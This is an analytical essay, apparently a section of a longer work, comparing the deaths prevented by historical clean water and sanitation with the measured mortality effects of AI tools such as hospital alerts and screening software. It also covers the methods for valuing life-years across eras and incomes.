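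The gap between the new estimate and Cutler and Miller's is wider for deaths at all ages. *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024), a review of research on many countries, lists the new coefficient for filtration as −0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with Cutler and Miller's −0.16.

Anderson, Charles and Rees also reran the original study and found errors in its data. In *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary of their work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, they report that correcting transcription errors cut the estimated effect on infant mortality by two-thirds. Using Census Bureau population figures consistently halved the estimated effect on total mortality. According to Gallardo-Albarrán, when they also corrected the dates of the water projects, the estimated effect on infant mortality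 shrank by more than 90 percent.

In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Cutler and Miller (2022) corrected what they called "unambiguous data mistakes". They lowered the share of the fall in total mortality that they attributed to clean water from 43 to 38 percent, and accepted that the effect on infants was smaller than they had first found.

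Cutler and Miller trace much of the remaining disagreement to the treatment of years when a project was only partly complete, and to the population figures. If a filtration plant served a third of a city in 1907 and everyone in 1911, a researcher has to decide when filtration began. Death rates also depend on population, which the census counted only once every ten years. If a researcher underestimates the population of a fast-growing city, its death rate will look too high, and correcting the figure near the date of filtration will make it look as if filtration saved lives. Cutler and Miller say that ideal population data are hard to find, so reading the same records more carefully may not settle the disagreement.

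The lower figure for infants now has better support, since both sides accept that the original was too high. The dispute over total mortality is still open. Cutler and Miller's revised position implies that older children and adults received a larger share of the benefit from clean water than first thought, since it lowers the estimated effect on infants but keeps the effect on the whole population nearly as large. This is awkward because diarrhea and other waterborne infections are most dangerous to the very young.

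Chlorine can make water safer despite these weak results. After Jersey City began using it on a large scale in 1908, most big American cities followed within a decade. This left researchers few untreated cities for comparison, and many of the treated ones already had filters. An average can also hide an effect on some groups. In related work described in the NBER summary, chlorination reduced deaths among Black infants by 9 percent but had no observable effect on deaths among White infants. One possible reason is that fewer Black families could afford to boil or disinfect their water before the city treated it.

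### Sewers, and the record outside the United States

A lack of sewers may explain why studies of clean water alone sometimes find so little effect. Clean water does limited good if waste near the house contaminates it again before anyone drinks it. Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin studied Boston and nearby towns between 1880 and 1920. Gallardo-Albarrán reports their coefficients for child mortality as 0.11 for clean water alone and −0.07 for sewers alone, neither distinguishable from zero. For towns with both, the equation adds a further −0.31, which brings the total to −0.27, or a fall of about 24 percent.

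Alsan and Goldin conclude that water and sewers together explain about a third of the fall in log child mortality. They worked in logs, so the comparable figure in Cutler and Miller's erratum is 30 percent, not 48. The two estimates are similar, but Alsan and Goldin's, for Boston, includes sewers and covers a period that begins 20 years earlier. Cutler and Miller's is for filters and chlorine and predates the correction of their data.

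Gallardo-Albarrán concludes that infant mortality usually fell by about 10 to 30 percent after places got clean water and sewers. The table below converts the coefficients in his review into percentages.

| Place and period | What changed | Fall in infant mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Boston area, 1880–1920 | Clean water and sewers | 21% |
| Germany, 1877–1913 | Waterworks and sewers | 10% |
| Sweden, 1875–1930 | Water, sewers or both | 16% |
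| Finland, 1870–1938 | Piped water, chlorine and sewers | 27% |
| Switzerland, 1876–1901 | Central water supply and sewers | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

Part of the variation comes from differences in the quality of the systems. In 1892 Hamburg's waterworks spread cholera by delivering contaminated river water. Neighboring Altona drew from the same river but filtered its water, and escaped the epidemic. A study that counts every waterworks as "clean water" would put Hamburg and Altona in the same category.

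Access also took time. Tokyo opened its waterworks in 1898, but many homes got taps only decades later. One study that Gallardo-Albarrán cites attributes 35 percent of the fall in Tokyo's infant mortality between 1921 and 1937 to the growing number of taps. A researcher who compared death rates just before and just after 1898 would have missed most of this effect.

Many of these estimates also have a technical problem. When places adopt an improvement such as clean water in different years, the standard equation uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for late ones. If the benefits keep growing, death rates among early adopters are still falling, and the method subtracts that fall from the apparent benefit to late adopters. Gallardo-Albarrán warns that in theory this can give an estimate the wrong sign, and that the studies he reviews have not dealt with it. The concern applies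 here because the benefits of water treatment did grow over time. Cutler and Miller found that it cut typhoid deaths by 26 percent at first and by a further 65 percent after five years.

### Deaths from other diseases

The larger estimates can't be right if clean water prevented only waterborne disease. By Cutler and Miller's corrected figures, the typhoid deaths it prevented made up 1.7 percent of the fall in total mortality, and all the waterborne deaths it prevented made up about 5 percent, compared with the 41 percent attributed to clean water.

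More than a century ago, two health officials, Hiram Mills in Massachusetts and J. J. Reincke in Hamburg, each saw deaths from many causes fall after a city filtered its water. Researchers call this the Mills-Reincke phenomenon. The likely explanation is that repeated infections from dirty water weaken people, who then die of something else. A child who survives typhoid in August may die of pneumonia in January, and the death certificate will list only pneumonia.

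Cutler and Miller attribute another 20 percent of the fall in total mortality to fewer deaths from pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria after water treatment. Some of the estimates behind that figure are hard to believe, since the coefficients for filtration alone imply that it halved deaths from meningitis and nearly halved those from diphtheria. Having fewer people weakened by bowel infections could explain part of that decline, but so could some other improvement in the same cities. Even with these diseases included, more than a quarter of the effect on total mortality has no identified cause.

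Estimates of the number of extra deaths differ greatly. Gallardo-Albarrán cites a study of Chicago in which four to seven people died of other causes for each additional death from typhoid. A study of more than a hundred Japanese cities put the number at about one. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, a paper on English cities, describes a similar split in the American research. The studies agree that filtration greatly reduced typhoid deaths, but much less about its effect on other causes. The evidence for some indirect effect seems strong, but the size of that effect is uncertain, and the number of lives that clean water saved depends heavily on it.

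### What randomized trials add

Historical comparisons can't rule out that something else improved at the same time as the water. Randomized trials avoid this problem because chance decides which families or villages get treated water. But few children die during any one trial, so most researchers measure diarrhea instead.

In *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023) combined trials from low- and middle-income countries. They found 52 suitable trials and asked the researchers who ran them for records of deaths, many of them unpublished. The first version of the analysis covered 15 trials, with 170 deaths among 11,701 children offered treated water or a protected source and 339 among 13,599 who were not. Comparing children within each trial gave a 28 percent reduction in the odds of death. Dividing one overall death rate by the other would suggest a larger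 reduction of 42 percent, but that mixes short trials with long ones and safer places with more dangerous ones.

The latest version covers 18 trials and gives an odds ratio of 0.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.93. If 50 of every 1,000 children would die before age five without treated water, their odds of death are 50 to 950. Multiplying those odds by 0.76 gives about 38 deaths per 1,000, and the ends of the interval give about 32 and 47. These estimates include families who were offered treatment but did not use it, so the benefit of drinking clean water is probably larger.

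GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) reached a lower figure from some of the same trials. Many of the trials also provided storage containers, soap or other kinds of treatment, and GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, wanted to know what chlorine does by itself. It kept five trials in which chlorine was the only water treatment and researchers followed the children for at least a year. Chlorine lowered deaths by about 14 percent, with an interval from a 32 percent fall to a 10 percent rise. After further adjustments for the programs it was considering, GiveWell expected a fall of 6 to 11 percent.

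GiveWell left a follow-up of a chlorine dispenser trial out of its average because it considered the reported effect implausibly large. That may have been sensible, but excluding a study because of its result pulls the average toward what the analyst already believed. GiveWell has since become more cautious. Its September 2025 *Lookback* on a grant for dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi gave a best guess of about 6 percent, with a middle range of 3 to 10 percent. GiveWell was then considering a large trial to measure deaths directly.

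Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024) criticized how Kremer's team chose its trials. Their *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"* raised major concerns about the conduct and reporting of the analysis and named apparently eligible trials that the analysis still left out. A broader review they had worked on, *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water*, combined 35 studies of water, sanitation and hygiene and found a 17 percent reduction in the odds of child death, with an interval from 8 to 26 percent. Supplying households with more water was the improvement most consistently associated with fewer deaths. A family with plenty of water can wash its hands and dishes more often, a benefit of piped supply that a trial of chlorine cannot measure.

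Like the historical studies, the trials found a larger fall in deaths than a reduction in bowel infections would explain. GiveWell notes that chlorine reduces diarrhea by about 23 percent and that bowel infections cause about 14.5 percent of young children's deaths in the poorest countries. Multiplying the two gives a fall in young children's deaths of only 3.3 percent. Either clean water also prevents deaths from other diseases, or the trials exaggerate its effect. GiveWell assumes that each death prevented from a bowel infection comes with about 2.7 prevented from other causes, which lies between the Japanese and Chicago estimates.

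### Electricity and infant deaths

Economists have studied the lives that electricity saved much less. Joshua Lewis studied rural America between 1930 and 1960, as power lines reached farms, and found that infant mortality fell as homes gained electricity. Several changes may explain the drop. Electric stoves put less smoke into the house than wood or coal stoves, refrigerators kept milk from spoiling, and washing machines left mothers more time for their babies. Electric pumps brought running water to farmhouses that had relied on a well.

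Electric pumps can bring running water to farms, which makes it hard to separate the deaths prevented by electricity from those prevented by sanitation. If a baby on a farm survives because the family can wash properly, a study of electricity and a study of running water could both count that life. The overlap is smaller in cities because many cities had piped water before most homes had electricity.

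It is uncertain how much electric refrigeration, seemingly electricity's best claim to saving lives, reduced infant deaths. In the early twentieth century, diarrhea killed far more American infants in summer than in winter, but this summer peak had largely disappeared by 1930. In a study summarized by the NBER, filtration cut diarrhea deaths among children under two by 15 percent in the cooler months but had no clear effect from June to September. Spoiled or contaminated food is a likely cause of the summer deaths, and the researchers suggest that better refrigeration may have helped reduce them. But the peak faded before most American homes had an electric refrigerator, so factory-made ice may deserve some of the credit.

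Lewis's study also can't give the total number of deaths that electricity prevented. It covers infants in the countryside and leaves out the effects of electric power on hospitals, vaccine storage and city waterworks. A count of lives saved at home also omits the people killed by smoke from coal-fired power plants.

The evidence supports a range of estimates even for clean water, the best-studied of these benchmarks. In a city of a million people with a death rate of about 19 per 1,000, the rate in Cutler and Miller's cities in 1900, clean water would prevent about 2,200 deaths a year if it caused 38 percent of the later decline, as they now estimate. It would prevent about 190, and perhaps none, if the coefficient of −0.01 from the 25-city study is right. AI might therefore save more lives than clean water by one estimate and far fewer by the other, so anyone comparing them should say which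 estimate they are using.

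## Counting the deaths that AI prevents

To count the deaths that AI prevents, before subtracting any it causes, an assessor needs to know how many people it reaches, how likely they were to die without it, and how far it lowers that risk:

deaths prevented = people reached × risk of death without AI × fraction by which AI lowers the risk

A hospital alert that covers 100,000 patients, 2 percent of whom would otherwise die, prevents 200 deaths if it lowers that risk by a tenth. Hospital records supply the number of patients and their usual risk. The reduction in risk has to come from a trial or a staggered rollout, and until recently almost nobody had tried to measure it. In 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol and his colleagues reviewed all 88 published randomized trials of medical AI. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* reports that none had reducing deaths as its main goal. Most tested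 an intermediate result, such as whether doctors found more polyps in the colon. Finding a polyp saves a life only if the polyp would have become a fatal cancer and removing it prevents that.

### Breast scans and clinic visits

The main result of Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening measures illness rather than deaths. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas on each scan and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, because some tumors grow too slowly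 to cause harm.

The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal scan and the next scheduled one. These cancers tend to be aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). They showed, as they had set out to, that AI screening was at most 20 percent worse than the standard method, but they did not show that it was better. Two years of follow-up is too short to expect a clear difference in deaths.

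In Kenya, an AI tool reduced clinicians' errors but had no clear effect on patients' health. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers with three years of training. As an officer types up a visit, AI Consult sends the notes to a language model, which comments on the diagnosis and treatment. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which covered about 40,000 visits, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Across all of Penda's clinics, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

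*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then measured illness in a randomized trial of almost the same tool. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers reversed the direction, to an odds ratio of 0.77 in favor of AI. The interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have had a modest benefit or none.

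Officers often disregarded the tool, which may have limited its effect. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases where the tool raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716. The tool also ran on GPT-4o, a model far weaker than those of late 2026. Penda already checked the quality of its care closely, which left less to improve.

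Only six patients died during the trial, about 0.06 percent. A common rule of thumb shows how large a trial would have to be to detect an effect on such a rare event. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference,

patients per group ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average risk in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. To detect a fall of one-fifth from a risk of 0.06 percent, researchers would need about 600,000 patients in each group. To detect a fall from 28 to 25 percent in an intensive care unit, they would need about 3,500. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest effects on rare events such as hospitalization and death could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. The AI itself would be a small part of the expense. At 4 cents per patient, running the model for 600,000 people would cost $24,000, far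 less than finding out what happened to them all.

### Hospital alerts

Hospital patients die often enough for researchers to count deaths directly. Most of the direct evidence that AI saves lives comes from software that warns hospital staff about patients in danger.

Topol described a trial at two hospitals in Taiwan as the first randomized trial of medical AI with death as its main outcome. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software read the electrocardiograms of 15,965 patients and, for a randomly chosen group, warned the physician if a patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of that group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. That is about one death prevented for every 140 patients. Most of the reduction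 was among patients the software had classified as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

Another trial used AI to look for a different problem, a heart that pumps too little blood, and found no effect on deaths. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 4.3 percent of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.5 percent in the control group. Both trials applied AI to electrocardiograms, but little can be inferred about one use of the software from the result of another.

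The largest effect in a randomized trial comes from CONCERN, an early warning system based on nurses' records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on the patient and write notes more often, sometimes before the patient's vital signs change much. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 37 of 74 hospital units in the northeastern United States to show staff a risk score based on these patterns. They counted 181 deaths with the score and 265 without it over 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 0.55 and 0.95 percent, or one death avoided for every 250 patients.

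The raw rates probably exaggerate the benefit, because 12 of the units without the score were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the units with it. After adjusting for intensive care and for patients' age and illnesses, Rossetti and colleagues estimated that the score lowered the risk of death by 36 percent, with an interval from 22 to 47 percent. That would be one death avoided for about every 300 patients.

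The method of counting may still favor the score. The 181 and 265 deaths include only those that were the patient's first serious event in the analysis. Patients in units with the score were 25 percent more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly, and some who later died there may be missing from the count. Patients moved between units, so the researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which they died.

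Keim‐Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark tested a display of AI-predicted risk on an 85-bed heart ward and found no improvement in deaths or emergencies over 10,422 stays. Staff moved 11 percent of patients into or out of the beds with the display, and sicker patients tended to go to those beds, which weakened the comparison. Neither this display nor CONCERN required staff to respond, so the lack of such a requirement does not explain why only CONCERN seemed to work.

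CONCERN's result allows a rough comparison with clean water. Suppose a city of a million people has 100,000 hospital stays a year and the alert covers three-quarters of them. If the adjusted estimate is right, the alert would prevent about 250 deaths a year. For a city of that size with the death rates of 1900, estimates of the deaths prevented by clean water ranged from about 190 a year, or perhaps none, to 2,200. The alert might therefore save as many lives as clean water did by the lowest estimates. This assumes that the alert would work as well in other hospitals and that the patients it saves do not die soon after going home.

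### Drugs designed with AI

Drugs discovered with AI have so far prevented few deaths, if any. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a treatment for the skin disease psoriasis, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. In two late-stage trials, 33 and 25 percent of patients who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1 percent on placebo, as Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* reports. The drug could improve many lives without changing the number of deaths.

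Drugs for deadlier diseases have to pass the same stages of testing. According to rough FDA figures given by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 percent of drugs pass the first stage of human trials, 33 percent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass the third. At those rates, about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three stages. AI may improve those odds, although one AI drug candidate has failed in the first stage and another in the second.

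### Why the method used for water works badly for AI

Cities installed water filters in different years, but a new chatbot becomes available almost everywhere on the same day. Suppose people in two cities start asking chatbots about their symptoms in the same month, and the death rate in both cities falls from 9.0 to 8.8 per 1,000. Comparing the two changes with difference-in-differences would give an effect of zero, even if chatbots had caused the entire fall.

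Comparing heavy chatbot users with people who rarely use them would not solve the problem, because heavy users may be younger or better educated, and so healthier to begin with. Randomized trials have a milder version of the same problem, since a doctor in the control group can open a chatbot on a phone.

AI's largest effect on health may come through discoveries, but it is hard to determine AI's share of the credit because many people and tools contribute to each one. Nimbus, for example, used both machine learning and physics-based simulation to discover the drug zasocitinib, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". A drug is also discovered once for the whole world, so an assessor cannot compare places with and without the discovery and has to estimate how much later it would have come without AI.

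Even within a hospital, it is hard to separate AI's effect on deaths from the effects of other changes. After 11 New Jersey hospitals adopted an AI warning system, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. The hospitals had also trained their staff and arranged for the system to call rapid response teams automatically. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, a senior author of the study attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm.

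### What curing cancer or heart disease would add

In rich countries most people now die old, so preventing a death usually adds far fewer years of life than saving an infant did in 1900. A life table shows how much this limits the possible gain. The table describes an imaginary group of newborns who face the death rates of a single calendar year throughout their lives. Life expectancy at birth is the average length of those lives.

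To see what a cure would do, an assessor removes one cause of death and recalculates how many people survive each age band:

survival without the cause = (survival with it)^(1 − *r*)

where *r* is the cause's share of deaths in that band. In the table below, 700 of 1,000 newborns reach 75 and 445 reach 85, so 64 percent of those alive at 75 survive the decade. Cancer causes 23 percent of the deaths in that decade. Without it, survival would be 0.64 to the power of 0.77, or 71 percent. The figures are illustrative, rounded to resemble American death rates in the mid-2020s.

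| Age | Alive at start of band | Deaths from cancer | Deaths from heart disease | Alive if nobody died of cancer | Alive if nobody died of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–44 | 1,000 | 8% | 8% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 45–54 | 950 | 20% | 20% | 954 | 954 |
| 55–64 | 915 | 27% | 22% | 926 | 926 |
| 65–74 | 840 | 29% | 22% | 870 | 866 |
| 75–84 | 700 | 23% | 22% | 764 | 751 |
| 85–94 | 445 | 12% | 27% | 539 | 528 |
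| 95 and over | 110 | 12% | 27% | 158 | 190 |

Life expectancy in this table is about 78.5 years. Ending all deaths from cancer would raise it to about 81, and so would ending all deaths from heart disease. Each cure adds only about 2.5 years because most of the people it saves are old and soon die of something else. Curing both would add nearly 6 years, slightly more than the two separate gains combined, because people spared by one cure would no longer die of the other disease.

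American life expectancy rose by 16 years between 1900 and 1940, nearly three times as much as curing both cancer and heart disease would add. But clean water was only one cause of that rise. A crude estimate, using Cutler and Miller's revised share of 38 percent, is that it added about 6 years. AI would have to end both diseases to match that. If the much lower estimate from the 25-city study is right, even a partial cure for one of them could be enough.

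The years gained per death prevented also differ. About 18 percent of people in the table die of cancer, so a cure that raises average life expectancy by 2.5 years adds about 14 years for each person it saves. A cure for heart disease adds about 11. A newborn saved in 1900 could expect to live 47 years. The limit is much less severe in countries where many children still die. A new malaria vaccine, for example, could add several decades to each life it saved.

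Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan would require slower aging as well as cures. The 95 percent fall in cancer deaths that he expects would add at most 2.5 years. Among adults, the risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving it at every age would add about eight years of life. Raising the lifespan from 79 to 150 years this way would take about nine halvings, cutting death rates to about one five-hundredth of today's.

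### A cure that arrives five years early

Breast cancer kills about 0.7 million women a year worldwide, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Suppose AI leads to a new drug in 2035 that researchers would otherwise have found in 2040. Suppose also that half of the women who would have died eventually get the drug, and that it saves 60 percent of them. The women it saves live another 15 years on average, close to the figure for cancer in the life table.

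deaths prevented per year = 700,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 210,000

deaths prevented by the earlier arrival = 210,000 × 5 = 1.05 million

life-years gained = 1.05 million × 15 = 15.75 million

Saving about 335,000 newborns at the life expectancy of 1900 would add as many life-years as the drug would. Counting only deaths would make the drug look three times as valuable as saving those newborns.

Three-quarters of these gains would come after 2040, so an assessment that stopped counting then would miss them. If use of the drug grew steadily over ten years, it would prevent only about 260,000 deaths in the first five. Without AI, use would not reach its full level until 2050, so the earlier start would keep saving additional lives until then.

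The result also depends on how much time AI saves from start to finish. If AI found the molecule five years early, but a shortage of laboratories and patients delayed the trials by three years, patients would get the drug only two years early. AI would then have prevented 420,000 deaths instead of 1.05 million.

### Rollouts and trials that could give a credible count

Hospitals are a promising place to look because they adopt software in different years, as cities did with water filters. In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied three South Korean hospitals that introduced an alert at different times. Across 164,761 admissions, in-hospital mortality was 15 percent lower after the alert was introduced. Their main analysis did not adjust for the calendar year, so general improvements in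 care could explain some or all of the drop. When they compared similar patients from the same hospital and year, mortality was 29 percent lower with the alert, but the estimate was much less precise. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

An earlier study of VUNO's software, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, is much weaker evidence. It compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients whom staff did not reassess or treat in that time. Mortality was 35 percent lower in the first group. But a patient who died an hour after the alert had little time to be reassessed or treated, and staff may have chosen not to intervene when they thought a patient could not be saved. Either would make the alerts look more effective than they were.

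VUNO's software has since gone through a much stronger test, a trial called VITAL-MD in which four South Korean hospitals switched to the alert in random order (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*). The trial was to enroll about 73,000 patients, and the researchers expect results in 2027. The random order removes the doubt about timing found in the water studies. However, the trial's main outcome is cardiac arrest, and deaths are a secondary outcome. With only four hospitals, an unrelated change at one could also distort the result.

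A planned trial in Taiwan would test software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced tubes and collapsed lungs. The main outcome would be deaths in the hospital, and *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* calls for 10,900 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 28 to 25 percent. But the researchers say they may change the main outcome after a pilot, perhaps to the time it takes to notice a misplaced tube. That would be easier to measure, but the main outcome would then be an intermediate result, as in other trials, rather than deaths.

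The New Jersey hospitals may already have the data to separate the effect of their whole program from general trends in care. They tried their warning system at one hospital before extending it to the other ten, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, so researchers could use the hospitals that were still waiting as a comparison group. This comparison would not separate the effect of the software from that of the training.

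For breast screening, the spread of AI across Sweden's regions offers a better opportunity to measure prevented deaths than further follow-up of the MASAI trial. Women from the trial's control group will increasingly have AI screening too, which will make any later difference in deaths harder to detect. Lund University reports that many regions have begun to use AI and more are expected to follow. If health officials randomly chose when each remaining region starts, researchers could compare breast cancer deaths in early and late regions. They would probably need about a decade of records, and the study would have to start before the last regions adopt AI.

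Since the market does not create differences in access to chatbots, researchers could create them by experiment. They could choose villages where few people use a health chatbot, offer free access and training to a random selection of them, and compare deaths there with deaths in the rest. Such a study would need a very large population because few people die in any one year. It would measure only the effect of the chatbot's advice, not the lives saved by drugs that AI helped to discover, since those drugs would eventually reach both groups of villages.

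## Putting a value on lives saved a century apart

Adding years of life to hours saved or cheaper light requires a common unit, and economists mostly use money. But the monetary value people place on their own survival rises with income, which makes it hard to compare lives saved by clean water in 1915 with lives saved by AI in 2026.

### From risky jobs to the value of a year

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Economists compare workers with similar schooling and experience whose jobs carry different risks of a fatal accident. In an example from Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, workers will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death only for another $500 a year, or about 25 cents an hour. Then

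VSL = extra pay / extra risk = $500 / 0.0001 = $5 million

A survey of such studies by W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy suggests a value of $5.5 million to $7.5 million per statistical life, in 2004 dollars. Murphy and Topel use $6.3 million, a figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

Wage studies have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and people who mind danger least tend to take the riskiest work. The studies also cover only people of working age, while clean water saved many children and AI is likely to save mostly older people.

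To allow for age, economists convert the VSL into a value per year of life:

value of a life-year = VSL / discounted years of life remaining

At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, a worker's 40 remaining years count as about 21, so a value of a statistical life of $6.3 million implies about $300,000 per life-year. Without discounting, it implies about $160,000. In Murphy and Topel's model, the value of a life-year varies with age, peaking at over $350,000 around age 50 and falling to less than half that by 80. The value of all remaining life falls from $7 million near age 30 to $2 million at 70.

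These values far exceed most people's pay, partly because people also value their free time. Murphy and Topel consider a 50-year-old man who earns $60,000 a year. Counting his free hours at his wage doubles that to $120,000, and he would pay more than this for another year because he values what he does with his money and time at more than $120,000. Their preferred figure is $373,000, but other plausible assumptions give figures from $169,000 to $731,000. The choice of figure matters little for ranking two technologies if the same one applies to both, but it matters a great deal when an assessor compares lives saved with something else, such as the cost of a waterworks.

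### Rebuilding the return of 23 to 1

Cutler and Miller used a value per life-year to estimate the return on clean water in American cities. They started from their original estimate that clean water lowered total mortality by about 13 percent. In an average city in their sample in 1915, that meant 1,484 fewer deaths a year. They assumed that each person saved would otherwise have died at 27, about half the life expectancy of the time, but lived another 39 years. That comes to about 57,900 life-years saved per city per year.

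For costs, they took the value of a city's entire water system, just under $300 million in 2003 dollars, and assumed that the city had to rebuild it every ten years. This deliberately overstates the cost of the health gains, since the pipes lasted much longer and also supplied water for washing, industry and fighting fires. The result is $29 million a year, or $500 per life-year.

Cutler and Miller then had to decide what a life-year was worth to people much poorer than Americans of 2003. They assumed that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises by 1.5 to 1.7 percent when income rises by 1 percent, a range of income elasticities taken from work by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn. Starting from $100,000 per life-year in 2003, they arrived at $11,723 for the earlier period, using income in 1930 because reliable figures did not go back much further. Multiplying that by 57,900 life-years gives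 benefits of $679 million, or 23 times the cost.

The $11,723 seems to contain a mistake. With a constant elasticity *η*, the value of a life-year in the past is

value then = value now × (income then / income now)^*η*

Income per person was about five times as high in 2003 as in 1930, so with an elasticity of 1.7, a life-year in 1930 was worth about $6,400. Multiplying the income ratio by 1.7, instead of raising it to that power, reproduces Cutler and Miller's figure. The correct formula lowers the return to about 13 to 1.

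The return also depends on the disputed effect of clean water on mortality. Cutler and Miller (2020) showed in *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”* that using the population figures their critics prefer lowers the coefficient for filtration from −0.13 to −0.08. The table below repeats the calculation for that estimate and others, with costs unchanged.

| Fall in total mortality | Deaths prevented per city per year | Cost per life-year | Return at $11,723 per life-year | Return at $6,400 per life-year |
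|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3%, as first published | 1,484 | $500 | 23 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 11.4%, Cutler and Miller's revised share | 1,280 | $580 | 20 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 7.7%, filters only, critics' population figures | 860 | $860 | 14 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 1.0%, filters only, from the 25-city study | 110 | $6,700 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Even the lowest estimate roughly covers the cost of a whole water system. The filters were only part of that cost, and the calculation leaves out nonfatal illnesses. Clean water was therefore probably a good investment even if the critics are right, but perhaps not one of the best ever made.

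### One life at three prices

Three cities of a million people illustrate how income affects the value of a life-year. In the first, an American city in 1915, water filters lower mortality by 7.7 percent, saving about 1,200 people and 47,000 life-years a year. In the second, an American city in 2026, a hospital alert prevents 250 deaths a year, a rough estimate from the CONCERN trial. Each of those patients lives another ten years, for a yearly gain of 2,500 life-years.

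The third city is in India in 2026. Suppose 600 of its children die each year before the age of five, and water treatment prevents about a quarter of those deaths, close to the estimate by Kremer and colleagues. If each child lives another 70 years, the gain is about 10,000 life-years.

American income per person has risen by nearly 40 percent since 2003, which brings the value of an American life-year to about $170,000 in 2003 dollars. Indian income, adjusted for local prices, is roughly an eighth of American income. With an income elasticity of 1.7, an Indian life-year is worth about $5,000.

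| | Clean water, US city, 1915 | AI alert, US city, 2026 | Clean water, Indian city, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per year | 47,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Value at local income at the time | $300 million | $425 million | $50 million |
| Value at local income today | $8 billion | $425 million | $50 million |
| One value for everyone ($50,000) | $2.4 billion | $125 million | $500 million |
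| Value at the time, as a share of local income | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The AI alert comes first, second or last depending on how the assessor values a life-year. It comes first when life-years are valued using the incomes of the time, although the American filters save nearly 19 times as many years of life. That ranking reflects how rich the patients are more than how much the technology helps them.

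Dividing by local income removes part of this distortion. As a share of income, American clean water is worth five times as much as the alert. The Indian program is worth only as much as the alert, because an elasticity above 1 means that poor people would give up a smaller share of their income for the same reduction in risk. With an elasticity of 1, the Indian gain would be about 3.3 percent of income, or four times that of the alert, which matches the ratio of life-years. An assessor who reports gains as a share of income should therefore state the elasticity used.

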